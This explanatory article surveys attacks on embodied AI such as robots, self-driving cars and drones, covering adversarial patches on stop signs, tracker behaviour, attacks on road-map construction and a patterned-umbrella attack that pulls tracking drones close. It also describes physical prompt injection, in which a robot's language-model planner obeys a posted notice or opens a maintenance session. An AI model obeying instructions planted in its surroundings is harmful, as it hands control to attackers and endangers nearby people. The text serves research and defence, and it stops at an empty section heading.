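# Cross-layer attacks on embodied AI, and why defending one layer at a time fails

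## What are the layers of an embodied AI system, and what is a cross-layer attack?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a physical body, such as a warehouse robot, a delivery drone or a self-driving car. Its learned models take part in a loop in which sensors take readings, software interprets the surroundings and decides what to do, motors carry out the decision, and the movement changes what the sensors pick up next. A layer is one stage of that loop or of the machinery that supports it. Five layers cover most systems: sensing, interpretation, planning, communication, and control and actuation. The last includes the motors and brakes and the programs that drive them.

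An attacker can interfere at any layer. A printed pattern can cause a vision model to make errors, a forged network message can pass for a genuine command, and a false satellite signal can make a drone miscalculate its position. A cross-layer attack is one designed to take effect through two or more layers, from one or more entry points.

Research on such attacks comes from fields that long had little contact with each other. Network security specialists studied robots' communication links, machine-learning researchers studied vision models' errors, and a newer group studied how to manipulate large language models (LLMs), the text-processing models behind chatbots. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, write that earlier work treated these layers "largely in isolation", although all three kinds of threat meet at the same interfaces in a robot with an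 LLM.

### One cycle of a warehouse robot

Suppose a wheeled robot must carry a box from a storage aisle to a packing station. It travels at 1.5 metres per second and runs its control loop ten times a second.

At the start of a cycle, the camera records an image and a lidar (a scanner that times reflected laser light) measures the distance to surrounding objects. These readings are only brightness values and distances. An object detector, usually a neural network, then interprets the image, marking one region as a pallet and another as a person. Other programs combine these detections with the lidar distances, the measured wheel rotation and a stored map. The result is the state estimate, the system's current best account of its own position and motion and of the objects nearby. In this example, it places the robot in aisle 7, with a pallet four metres ahead and a person walking on the left.

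The planner works from the state estimate, not the picture. It chooses a path round the pallet and sends it to the motor controller as a message. In many robots the detector, planner and motor controller are separate programs that exchange messages through middleware such as ROS 2 (the second version of the Robot Operating System). The controller turns the path into wheel speeds, which a safety filter may check against physical limits before they reach the motors. The robot rolls forward 15 centimetres, and the camera takes its next image from a slightly different place.

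Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from Wuhan University, write the same loop as

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, mₜ the stored context and memory at time t, and oₜ the raw observation. The system uses these to form a state estimate sₜ, an internal line of reasoning hₜ, a plan pₜ and an executable action aₜ. The action changes the robot's condition, rₜ₊₁, and then the physical surroundings, xₜ₊₁. The sensors take the next observation from those surroundings.

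The loop is vulnerable because later stages mostly accept what they receive from earlier ones. If the pallet is missing from the state estimate, a planner that is working correctly will send the robot into it. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that perception, planning and control modules rarely pass on their uncertainty explicitly, so the planner may receive "aisle clear" with no indication of how doubtful that finding was.

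The other feature is that errors carry over from one cycle to the next. A robot whose heading is off by two degrees drifts about 35 centimetres sideways over ten metres, and its camera is then looking at a different scene from the one the planner allowed for. Ma and colleagues argue that tightly coupled loops amplify small errors in this way, which is true of some errors but surely not all, because robots also use feedback to recover. A detector that misses the pallet in one image may find it in the next, with several metres still to spare. Whether a loop amplifies or damps an error depends on the machine, its speed and its surroundings.

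### Modular and single-model designs

The warehouse robot is modular. Separate programs recognise, estimate, plan and control, and an engineer can inspect each one's output. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of AI in self-driving cars, that most industrial driving systems at the time were modular because engineers could more easily debug and interpret such designs and add fixed safety rules to them. Developers used designs in which one neural network did the whole job only for demonstrations.

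Research has since moved towards a single model, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written or spoken task into movements. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 25 concern VLAs. With a VLA, the loop's middle quantities sₜ, hₜ and pₜ may never appear outside the model. The warehouse robot might then have no "aisle clear" record for a second program to compare with the lidar. Liu and colleagues conclude that with such an opaque model, enforcement depends almost entirely on limits imposed further down, at the controls, and that the cause of a failure becomes difficult to trace. The outer layers remain, because a robot with a VLA still has a camera, a network and motors, and an attacker can still reach each of them.

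Many robots fall between the two designs. Nagaraja and colleagues model a ground robot that sends its sensor readings to a nearby server. Software on the server turns the readings and the view from an external camera into a structured description of the scene, adds the operator's task, and sends both to an LLM in the cloud. The LLM returns a plan, another program matches the plan to the robot's available skills, and the commands go to the robot over a wireless link. The plan can be inspected, as in a modular design, but each planning cycle depends on a language model run by an outside company.

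### Where to draw the lines between layers

The division into layers is a convention. The oldest and simplest scheme, sense–plan–act, follows the order in which a robot processes information. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the machine by technical responsibility into four layers: physical interaction; system and middleware; algorithm and decision; and cloud-edge and data ("edge" means computers close to the robot). The two schemes sort the parts of the warehouse robot quite differently.

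| Part of the robot | Sense–plan–act | Four-layer scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | Sense | Physical interaction |
| Object detector and state estimate | Sense | Algorithm and decision |
| Route planner | Plan | Algorithm and decision |
| Program that computes wheel speeds | Act | Algorithm and decision |
| Wheel motors and brakes | Act | Physical interaction |
| Messages between programs | No place | System and middleware |
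| Server that supplies updates and maps | No place | Cloud-edge and data |

Feng and colleagues call their four-layer scheme "not the only decomposition" and do not claim that it is better for every purpose. They object that sense–plan–act pipelines leave out the cloud and the life cycle of data. A malicious software update, for instance, has no entry point in such a pipeline. The four-layer scheme covers these but puts state estimation and planning in the same layer. An error that passes from the state estimate to the planner therefore stays inside one layer, although it has crossed from one program to another and a check could have been placed between them. The five layers listed at the beginning separate those two programs and give communication its own layer, but they treat the cloud as just another thing at the far end of a network link.

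Other surveys divide the machine into layers differently. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) orders its layers by increasing capability, from door cameras that only recognise faces to robots with memory and tools. So whether an attack counts as cross-layer can depend on which scheme one uses. The corrupted information follows the same route in every scheme, from the item the attacker falsified, through the programs that relied on it, to what the machine did as a result.

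### Four parts of an attack

Liu and colleagues describe an attack by just that route. Their notation is

A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system with more power to decide or act. B₀ is the first trust boundary that the attacker compromises. It corresponds to the entry point, where the attacker first makes information in the system untrustworthy. M is the mechanism, or technical method, of the attack. P = (B₁, …, Bₖ) is the propagation path, the sequence of later boundaries that the corrupted information crosses. E is the final effect, which for a robot is usually a movement or a failure to move.

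Suppose someone tapes a notice to a shelf in the warehouse, and a robot with a language-model planner obeys it. The fault is that the planner treated text in the surroundings as an order. The camera and text recognition worked correctly. Here B₀ is the meaning of that text, M is physical prompt injection (placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction), P runs through visual encoding, planning and action generation, and E is the robot leaving its route. If the attacker instead shines a light into the camera until the image is wrong, and the robot leaves its route in the same way, E is unchanged but B₀ has moved to the sensor signal. The remedies have little in common. A more robust vision model may help against the light, but it would only make the robot read the notice more reliably. To resist the notice, the robot needs a rule about whose words count as orders.

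For this reason Liu and colleagues classify attacks by entry point rather than outcome, using twelve attack surfaces. This rule is clear in most cases but hard to apply in a few. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that lies dormant until a trigger appears. Liu and colleagues assign it to the training stage even if the camera picks up the trigger months later. They also concede that assigning labels takes judgement when a single model combines perception, reasoning and action. Feng and colleagues describe an attack by its entry, path, consequence, stealth or persistence, and "coupling interface", the junction where the error passes from one part of the system to another. Identifying the coupling interface is useful to defenders because they can put a check there.

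### Three kinds of cross-layer attack

In a **propagating attack**, the attacker enters once and the system carries the error onward. For example, someone sticks a printed pattern on a pallet in aisle 7. The detector misses the pallet, the state estimate lists the aisle as free, the planner routes the robot through it, and the motors drive at full speed. Feng and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which a laser pulse injected at a sensor produces a nonexistent object in the perception output and the vehicle brakes hard for it. Any later stage could stop such an attack, provided it has some evidence the attacker has not corrupted, such as a lidar reading of the pallet.

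A **simultaneous attack** enters at several layers at once, often to remove that evidence. Suppose the robot compares its own camera with a report from a ceiling camera and halts when the two disagree. The attacker uses the pattern to hide the pallet from the robot's detector and, at the same time, forges the network message carrying the ceiling camera's report. Either step alone would make the robot halt, but together they make both sources show an empty aisle, so the robot keeps moving. A related problem exists within the sensing layer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that combining images with text may make models somewhat more resilient, but that other studies found such models vulnerable to attacks on all their input types at once.

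In a **stepwise attack**, one step gains the access that the next step needs. An attacker outside the warehouse network puts up a notice that the robot's language model interprets as a request to open a remote maintenance session. The notice does no harm by itself, but the attacker uses the session to alter the stored speed limit, and the next day the robot takes a corner too fast. Nagaraja and colleagues include such attacks in their threat model. Their attackers start without privileged access to run programs on the system, but may combine abilities, such as tampering with a wireless link and supplying false images, to cross several boundaries. The study traces three chains from an outside entry point to unsafe movement and bases each on at least one published attack, but does not run the chains on a robot.

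Backdoors do not fit neatly into one of these kinds. NIST observes that they require control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use. If the attacker has to set up the trigger, the attack is stepwise, with a long interval between the steps. If the trigger is an ordinary object that appears without the attacker's involvement, the attack looks more like a propagating one that began in the training data.

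### What the attacker knows

Security researchers also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. The attacker can then calculate which change to an input will most disturb the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can sometimes design an attack on a different model and transfer it to the target.

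NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong. Researchers make it to test a system against the worst case and to learn whether a defence survives an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs attacks to defeat it. Black-box attacks are more practical because they use only the access that ordinary users have.

These terms were made for single models, and an attacker rarely has the same access to every part of a robot. Its maker may combine a vision model that anyone can download with a planner that nobody outside the company has seen. An attacker then has white-box access at the interpretation layer and black-box access at the planning layer. Liu and colleagues add a system-level attacker, who may reach the robot's internal messages, network links or credentials without necessarily knowing anything about the models' parameters. They also treat physical proximity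 separately, because a printed pattern works only from certain distances and angles. When a study calls its attack "black-box", the label therefore describes access to one model and may not apply to the rest of the robot.

### Testing one layer at a time

Most robustness tests evaluate one model at a time. For example, a researcher shows an object detector images with and without an adversarial patch (a printed or displayed pattern optimised to make a vision model err) and counts how often it misses the object. If the patch causes many misses, the attack is a component-level success, meaning that the attacked model gives a wrong output. System-level success also requires the complete vehicle or robot to do what the attacker wants in the physical world.

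Research has concentrated heavily on attacks against individual components. Li and colleagues list 29 attacks on visual perception, 20 white-box and 9 black-box, each against a single target such as a detector or a tracker. This does not mean the experiments stopped at that target, and several did use driving simulators. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on self-driving, most of them from 2017 to 2021, and found a system-level evaluation in 25.4% of the work, and in only 7.4% of the work on camera-based object detection. More than 86% of the work targeted perception, and none of it studied attacks on prediction or planning. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined earlier studies of attacks that hide objects such as stop signs from a detector, and reports that all of them judged success by the rate of missed detections per image. These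 counts are several years old and cover only driving, so they do not measure current practice in robotics.

Testing this way is sensible because a detector and a folder of images cost little, other laboratories can repeat the experiment, and a failure is easy to locate. But the result can overstate the danger if the patch works on the images and the vehicle stops anyway. It can also understate the danger. In the warehouse, the robot would halt safely if the detector were attacked while the ceiling camera worked, or if the network were attacked while the detector worked correctly, but attacking both at once sends the robot into the pallet. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that safety is not compositional, meaning that parts which are each safe can form an unsafe whole. Their argument is based on how these systems work, and experiments are needed to show how often it holds for real machines.

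## Why can an attack fool the perception model and still not change what the vehicle does?

A vehicle rarely acts on a single image. Its camera records dozens of frames on the way to a stop sign, and an attacker who wants the vehicle to drive past must hide the sign in the frames that determine whether it stops. The usual component-level score, an average rate of missed detections, does not show in which frames the detector missed the sign.

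### A stop sign in a closed loop

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, from a team at the University of California, Irvine and Drexel University, measured how much this matters. The team tested three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, on four detectors. Each attack is a pattern printed on the face of the sign. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process an image in one pass, and the fourth was the slower Faster R-CNN.

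The team printed full-size signs, filmed them from the roadway at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and ran the detectors on the footage to get a detection rate for each of nine distance bands. They then tested the driving in a simulator, using a car with a tracker, a route planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and the speed control from openpilot, a driver-assistance product. As the car approached the sign, a program deleted detections at random to match the detection rate measured at that distance. The test was closed-loop because braking changed how far away the sign was in the next frame. The team made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), the usual speeds on roads with stop signs.

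The strongest attack, RP₂ against YOLO v2, had an average success rate of 71.2% at fooling the detector, and the average across the five pairings of attack and detector was about 45%. Yet wherever the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, it also stopped for the attacked sign in every run.

The 71.2% is itself less impressive than it looks, as the detection rates for YOLO v2 show.

| Distance to the sign | Detects unaltered sign | Detects sign with RP₂ pattern |
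|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The average gives each of the nine bands equal weight. In the five farthest bands, YOLO v2 could not find the unaltered sign either, so the attack scored almost 100% there without hiding anything. Over the four nearest bands, the attack's success rate averages about 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the patterned sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

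### How a tracker carries an object through missed frames

Even when the detector misses an object, the vehicle's behavior may not change, because a tracker sits between the detector and the planner. The tracker is a program that keeps a list of the objects around the car.

1. The detector reports a sign. The tracker waits for more reports before it trusts this one, since a single detection may be a mistake. With Apollo's settings, it creates a track after four detections in a row.
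2. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where the sign should now appear. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, a method that combines a prediction with a new measurement according to how reliable each is.
3. If the detector reports a sign near the predicted position, the tracker corrects its estimate and sets its count of misses to zero.
4. If the detector reports nothing there, the tracker keeps the sign at the predicted position and adds one to the count. The planner still receives a stop sign.
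5. The tracker deletes the sign only when the count reaches a limit. That limit is six frames in Apollo, five in Autoware (an open-source driving system) and forty in one research tracker.

Suppose a tracker already holds the sign and has a limit of ten, and an attack makes the detector miss 70% of frames. If each frame is independent of the others, the chance that ten given frames are all misses is

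0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8%. A single detection anywhere in the ten sets the count back to zero. With Apollo's limit of six the chance would be 11.8%, and with a limit of forty it would be less than one in a million.

But the attacker gets more than one window of ten frames. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, a car records about 45 frames between 45 and 15 metres from the sign, which make 36 overlapping windows. The chance that the detector misses the sign in every frame of at least one window is about 30%. The rule for creating tracks then helps the attacker. If the tracker needs four detections in a row to restore the sign, and the detector finds it in only 30% of frames, the chance of restoring it within the next second is about one in ten.

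Misses are also unlikely to be independent. Consecutive frames show the sign at nearly the same size and angle and in the same light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If the overall miss rate stays at 70% but the detector follows any miss with another 95% of the time, the chance that ten given frames are all misses is now 0.7 × 0.95⁹, or about 44%. In the extreme case, where the detector misses either every frame or none, the chance is 70%. Dependence can also help the car. A detector that repeatedly misses seven frames and then finds the sign in three has the same 70% miss rate but never loses the track.

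Two attacks can produce the same component score even if one never changes what the vehicle does and the other usually does. The length of an unbroken run of misses is therefore more informative than the share of misses. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) used this kind of measure, comparing printed patterns by how long a pedestrian wearing them stayed undetected. The pedestrian wore each pattern on the chest and was filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. However, the detectors only processed the recorded video and did not control the car.

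In the stop-sign experiment, the simulator deleted each detection separately, so misses within a distance band were independent of one another. If real misses come in longer runs, the simulation understated how effective the attacks would be on a road.

### Which frames decide the outcome

The team traced the attacks' failure to two faults in how their designers had optimised the patterns. One was the choice of image sizes. To make a pattern work at many distances, designers optimise it on pictures of the sign at many sizes, and they had chosen those sizes uniformly. A moving camera does not see them uniformly. A sign of width L at distance D appears at size s = fL/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car travels at a constant speed v and the camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames per unit of image size is

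ηLf / (v s²)

A sign appears 50 pixels across in about four times as many frames as it appears 100 pixels across. The earlier designs gave too much weight to the brief, close views in which the sign looks large.

The other fault was that the designers did not model the car. Hiding a sign matters only while the car is close enough to detect an unaltered sign but still far enough away to brake for it. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 still found the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames. The tracker was therefore still tracking the sign when the car reached the last point where it could brake in time.

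The team's redesigned attack, SysAdv, corrects both faults. It samples each image size s with probability proportional to 1/s², and only from the part of the approach that affects whether the car stops. In the six settings they compared, the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose from zero to about 70% on average. Results ranged from 10% for FTE against YOLO v5 at 25 mph, even after an extra adjustment, to 100% in three settings. Correcting only the size distribution gave about 20%, and only the range about 28%.

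The usual score, an attack's overall success rate against the detector, reflects little of this. For RP₂ at 25 mph, the redesign raised that score modestly, from 71.2% to 87.8%. Within the decisive stretch, it raised the success rate from 33.1% to 84.6%, and the car went from always stopping to never stopping.

The stop-sign study's finding that the original attacks had no effect does not hold under all the conditions it tested. The team also ran the unmodified FTE attack at 35 mph, varying the tracker and the braking strength. Under hard braking (6 m/s²), the car always stopped. Under gentler braking (3.4 m/s²), it crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. Braking strength mattered because a car at that speed needs about 20 metres to stop under hard braking but 36 under gentle braking, and YOLO v5 missed the sign in nearly every frame beyond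 30 metres. Another test replaced the stop sign with a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt. The original T-shirt attack led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in about 82%.

Weather moves the decisive stretch too. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the distance for a comfortable stop as

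s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is now the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is 25.8 metres on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet. The wet distance is longer than the 45 metres at which the stop-sign team began filming, and they filmed only on sunny days. A pattern that fails on a dry road might therefore succeed in rain, although some detectors would also miss an unaltered sign at 50 metres.

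### Traffic signs and commercial cars

All of this concerned open research software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently deceived the recognition system of a commercial car on the road. Several members of the stop-sign team then tried to find out how general such results were in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States.

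They used the same three attacks, but in black-box form, designing each pattern on one of two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, giving 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph across the roof of a parking structure. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should.

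Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time. Both successes were stop-sign attacks on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. But on that one car, both attacks did better than their original papers suggested they would, and one of them had transferred only 18.9% of the time between research models. The low average across manufacturers therefore understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable model.

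Wang and colleagues suspect that one major reason the attacks failed is that the cars keep signs in memory for a long time. They held up a sign in front of each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Unlike the tracker described above, these cars seem to store a sign until they have passed its position, however long that takes. To hide a sign from them, an attacker must prevent any detection long enough to be stored during the whole approach.

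The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the one car without this memory resisted all six patterns tried on it, and the one car that two patterns deceived had the memory. Differences between the cars' detectors must also matter. The low speed probably helped the cars too. At 5 mph the last 50 metres take over 20 seconds, compared with about three at 35 mph, so the camera had many more chances to find the sign. The researchers judged success by the dashboard, so the experiment did not show how a car would have braked.

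One estimate of how memory affects published attacks divides the approach into segments and multiplies their success rates, since a hiding attack has to succeed in every segment. For white-box attacks on research detectors, the estimated success rate fell from an average of 56.8% to 6.6% for RP₂ and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. SIB remained a serious attack, falling from 87.1% to 45.1%.

The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear. Such an attack needs to succeed in only one segment, because the car then remembers the false sign. A per-frame score therefore understates the danger. Suppose there are five segments and either kind of attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each. Hiding a real sign through all five then has a 3.1% chance of success, while making a false one appear in at least one has a 96.9% chance. Measured per frame, SIB's hiding attack looked stronger than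 its appearing attack, but the order reversed once Wang and colleagues allowed for memory. When transferred to other detectors, the hiding attack then succeeded 12.4% of the time and the appearing attack 64.2%.

### Tests on small physical vehicles

Few studies so far follow an attack through to the vehicle's behaviour. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) selected 21 papers that met its criteria from 9,748 search results. It also filtered by place of publication, so it may have missed some relevant studies.

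*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports attacks on small wheeled robots that follow a marked road at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network uses the lower half of each camera image to predict the point to steer towards, which a simple controller converts into a steering command. The robots have no object tracker like the one in the stop-sign experiment, so an error in one frame can affect the steering almost immediately. Each attack was run ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack in each run.

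Perception errors did affect the steering. The average steering deviation, on the scale of the robot's own steering commands, was 0.018 in normal driving. It rose to 0.272 when small calculated changes to the image pixels misled the network, and to 0.274 when a projector cast false lane lines onto the floor. Cutting the frame rate by about three quarters is also a severe fault, but it changed the steering by less than 0.1, probably because little happens between frames at walking pace.

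The most elaborate pixel attack ran on the robot's own computer and increased the processing time per frame by 3,360%, so the delay as well as the false pixels may have contributed to the steering deviation of 0.419. All the attacks except the projector also assume an intruder who already has access to the robot's software. The paper notes that steering deviation is a stand-in for danger, as the tests did not measure whether the robots left the lane or hit anything. The tests therefore show that errors affect steering more directly on a machine without a tracker, but not how often this leads to an accident.

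### Small map errors and large planning errors

Trackers and sign memory keep many perception errors from changing what the vehicle does, but a planner can make those errors worse. Many self-driving systems now draw their own map of the road as they go, and the planner treats the road edges on that map as the limits of where it may drive. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, attacked MapTR, a model that builds such a map from six cameras. They used an image generator trained on real driving scenes to search for ordinary-looking changes to a street, such as shadows or wet patches, that would cause MapTR to make mistakes. Two vision-language models rated 80–84% of the altered images as realistic, compared with 97–99% of the originals.

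The researchers then gave each faulty map to A*, a standard route-search program that assigns a penalty to each patch of ground and finds the route with the lowest total penalty. They counted a plan as off-road if it crossed a boundary that MapTR had drawn from the original images. They counted a false stop if the plan ended more than 5 metres short of its goal or strayed more than 3.5 metres sideways from the original route. For comparison, they ran two older kinds of attack, one that slightly changes pixels all over the image and one that places a conspicuous patch at the roadside. These are the results over 100 scenes for attacks meant to erase road boundaries.

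| Attack | Boundaries erased | Plans off-road | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 72.0% | 55% | 34% |
| Ordinary-looking changes | 57.7% | 52% | 33% |
| Roadside patch | 19.2% | 39% | 20% |

The roadside patch erased only 1.6 of about eight boundaries per scene, yet 39% of the plans went off the road. The pixel attack erased nearly four times as many boundaries, but its off-road rate was only 16 percentage points higher, probably because a route search looks for the easiest way through. One missing boundary beside the car opens a gap that the search will use, and erasing five more at the far end of the scene changes little.

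When the goal was to add false boundaries, the pixel attack made MapTR draw 20% fewer boundaries, so a test of MapTR alone would have recorded the attack as a failure. Yet it still caused false stops in 25% of scenes, compared with 33% for the ordinary-looking changes, which did add boundaries.

MapTR also makes many mistakes without any attacker. On 6,008 unaltered samples, it missed at least one boundary or divider 97.5% of the time. According to Wang, Song and colleagues, the planner tolerates most of these errors because they only shorten a line slightly. But on samples chosen for especially bad errors, up to 28% of the plans went off-road. A few errors in the wrong place can therefore ruin the route, even though the same planner tolerates most of the same model's errors.

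The study's planning figures can also overstate an attack's effect. It reports that the ordinary-looking changes corrupted 96% of planned routes, but it counts a route as corrupted if its cost increases by any amount. By the same measure, a roadside patch meant to add boundaries corrupted 87% of routes, even though it left the number of boundaries almost unchanged. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of planners that go straight from images to a route. On one recorded drive, a patch of random texture achieved a "spurious" 100% success rate against one planner, with no change in collisions. The off-road and false-stop rates are more informative because they describe things a vehicle should not do.

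Even these rates come from single moments in recorded drives. The car never drove the faulty route, so the tests don't show whether MapTR would have found the missing boundary again in the next frame. When the researchers gave the boundary-erasing images to VAD, a driving model that plans directly from camera images and uses several frames, its path shifted by about half a metre on average. They also chalked two of the patterns onto a closed road. In the new footage, MapTR missed a lane divider in one case and detected a nonexistent pedestrian crossing in the other, but no vehicle used the resulting maps to drive.

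The map attack is strong evidence that a small perception error can greatly change a plan, but weaker evidence about what a moving car would do. The stop-sign experiment did follow the car to the stop line, though only in simulation. The simulated car stopped for the RP₂ sign every time, even though that attack had a component score of 71.2%. The roadside patch scored only 19.2% but sent more than a third of the plans off the road. The two experiments differ too much to compare the attacks' danger directly, but a component score can clearly overstate or understate an attack's effect on the rest of the system.

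## How does a false sensor reading become a wrong movement, even when several sensors are combined?

A motor controller receives only a few numbers that other programs compute from the camera image, such as the distance to a person or the car's offset from the middle of its lane. A false reading causes a wrong movement when it alters one of those numbers and no later stage corrects it. An object tracker can keep following an object through a few missed frames, but this does not help if the false number arrives in every frame and changes smoothly.

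### A drone that judges distance by size

Many consumer drones can follow a person and film them from a constant distance. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks this function with a patterned umbrella. The person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, which then flies close enough for the person to catch it with a net gun or knock it down. That person might be a smuggler escaping a border patrol or the victim of a stalker, so the paper's use of "attack" doesn't imply that the attacker is in the wrong.

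An operator starts the tracking by drawing a box round the person on the screen, and the software keeps the image inside the box as a template. In every later frame, a neural network called a single-object tracker searches near the last position for the region that best matches the template. It outputs a new box and a confidence score. The controller steers to keep the box centred in the image and flies forward or backward to keep it the same size.

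Box size indicates distance because, as with the stop sign, an object's apparent size is its real size times the focal length f, divided by its distance. If the box shrinks, the person has presumably walked away, so the drone follows. This works only while the box encloses the same object. The umbrella's pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead, so the controller moves the drone closer, as if the person had walked away.

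The same relation gives the distance d at which the drone will stop. Let sₕ be the person's height, sᵤ the width of the umbrella, d₀ the starting distance, and r the fraction of the umbrella's width that the box spans. The drone advances until the box looks as large as the person did at the start:

f·sᵤ·r/d = f·sₕ/d₀, so d = (sᵤ/sₕ)·r·d₀

Suppose the person is 1.7 metres tall, the umbrella is 1 metre across, and the drone starts 10 metres away. If the box spans half the umbrella, the drone stops about 2.9 metres away. The controller works correctly throughout, but it has no second distance measurement to compare with the box.

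### Why the pull must be progressive

With a fixed r, the drone settles at one distance. To bring it within half a metre in this example, r must fall to 0.085, so the box must span less than a tenth of the umbrella. From 10 metres away, a patch that small covers very few pixels, so the tracker has little to match with its template.

The simpler version of the attack, which did not model the approach, ran into this limit. Optimising a pattern against a tracker called MixFormer produced something that resembled a standing human figure. The tracker stayed locked onto that figure at every distance, so r hardly changed.

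For the progressive version, the researchers simulated the drone's whole approach. They reduced the distance in steps, rendered the umbrella as the camera would record it at each step, and optimised a single pattern to work at all of them. At each distance, the tracker's box had to be small enough to make the drone fly on to the next, and the tracker's confidence had to stay high because the controller ignores low-confidence boxes. The finished pattern is a cascade of shapes. As the drone approaches and the camera picks up finer detail, the box shrinks onto a smaller part of the umbrella, which makes the drone move closer again. When the researchers filmed printed umbrellas at a series of distances, r kept falling as the camera came nearer.

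### What the trials showed

Xie and colleagues built their own tracking drone for the white-box trials. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box had returned to its original size. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, and counted a trial as successful if the drone ended within a given range. The ranges correspond to a net gun (9 metres), a published projector attack on stereo depth cameras (6 metres) and a collision (0.5 metres).

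| Tracker | Progressive pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | No | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet | No | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN-AlexNet | No | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-MobileNet | No | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |

The 9-metre column is weak evidence because, if the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven trials met the criterion before the drone moved. The last column is much more informative, since no trial began near half a metre and only the progressive patterns reached that distance.

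Even so, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65%. The researchers also tested the patterns with the same person and in the same place as in the videos they had used to optimise them. Carrying the drone preserved the feedback between its movement and the images, but left out wind, delay, overshoot and any protective behaviour in the flight software.

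The attack appeared much less effective on recorded video, where its success was averaged over a range of requirements for box size and tracker confidence. The simple pattern scored only 17.0% against SiamRPN-AlexNet, although it brought the drone within 6 metres from every starting point. The scoring is strict, because a pattern that cut the tracked area by exactly half every time would get only about 50%. The progressive patterns averaged 53.6% across the four trackers, and 34.0% when both the person and the place were new.

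In the black-box trials, three commercial drones each made ten real flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres from the person. It came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never within half a metre. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow people from only about 2 metres away, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. An ordinary black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests, so covering the person was not enough to make the drones approach.

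Of the printed umbrellas, only the simple MixFormer pattern with the human-like figure worked on the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues had already found that simple patterns transferred better between research trackers than progressive ones, with average scores of 13.1% and 4.0%. The cascade that pulls a drone all the way in depends on details of one particular tracker, while many trackers will accept a small human shape as a target. The 100% result and the commercial results therefore come from different patterns, and nobody has yet shown a progressive pattern pulling a drone all the way in when the attacker did not know its software.

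The researchers suspect that the two light drones crashed partly because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on tracking state and rushed to catch up with a target that seemed to be moving away. The hand-carried trials could not reproduce this behavior.

### Keeping the false picture consistent

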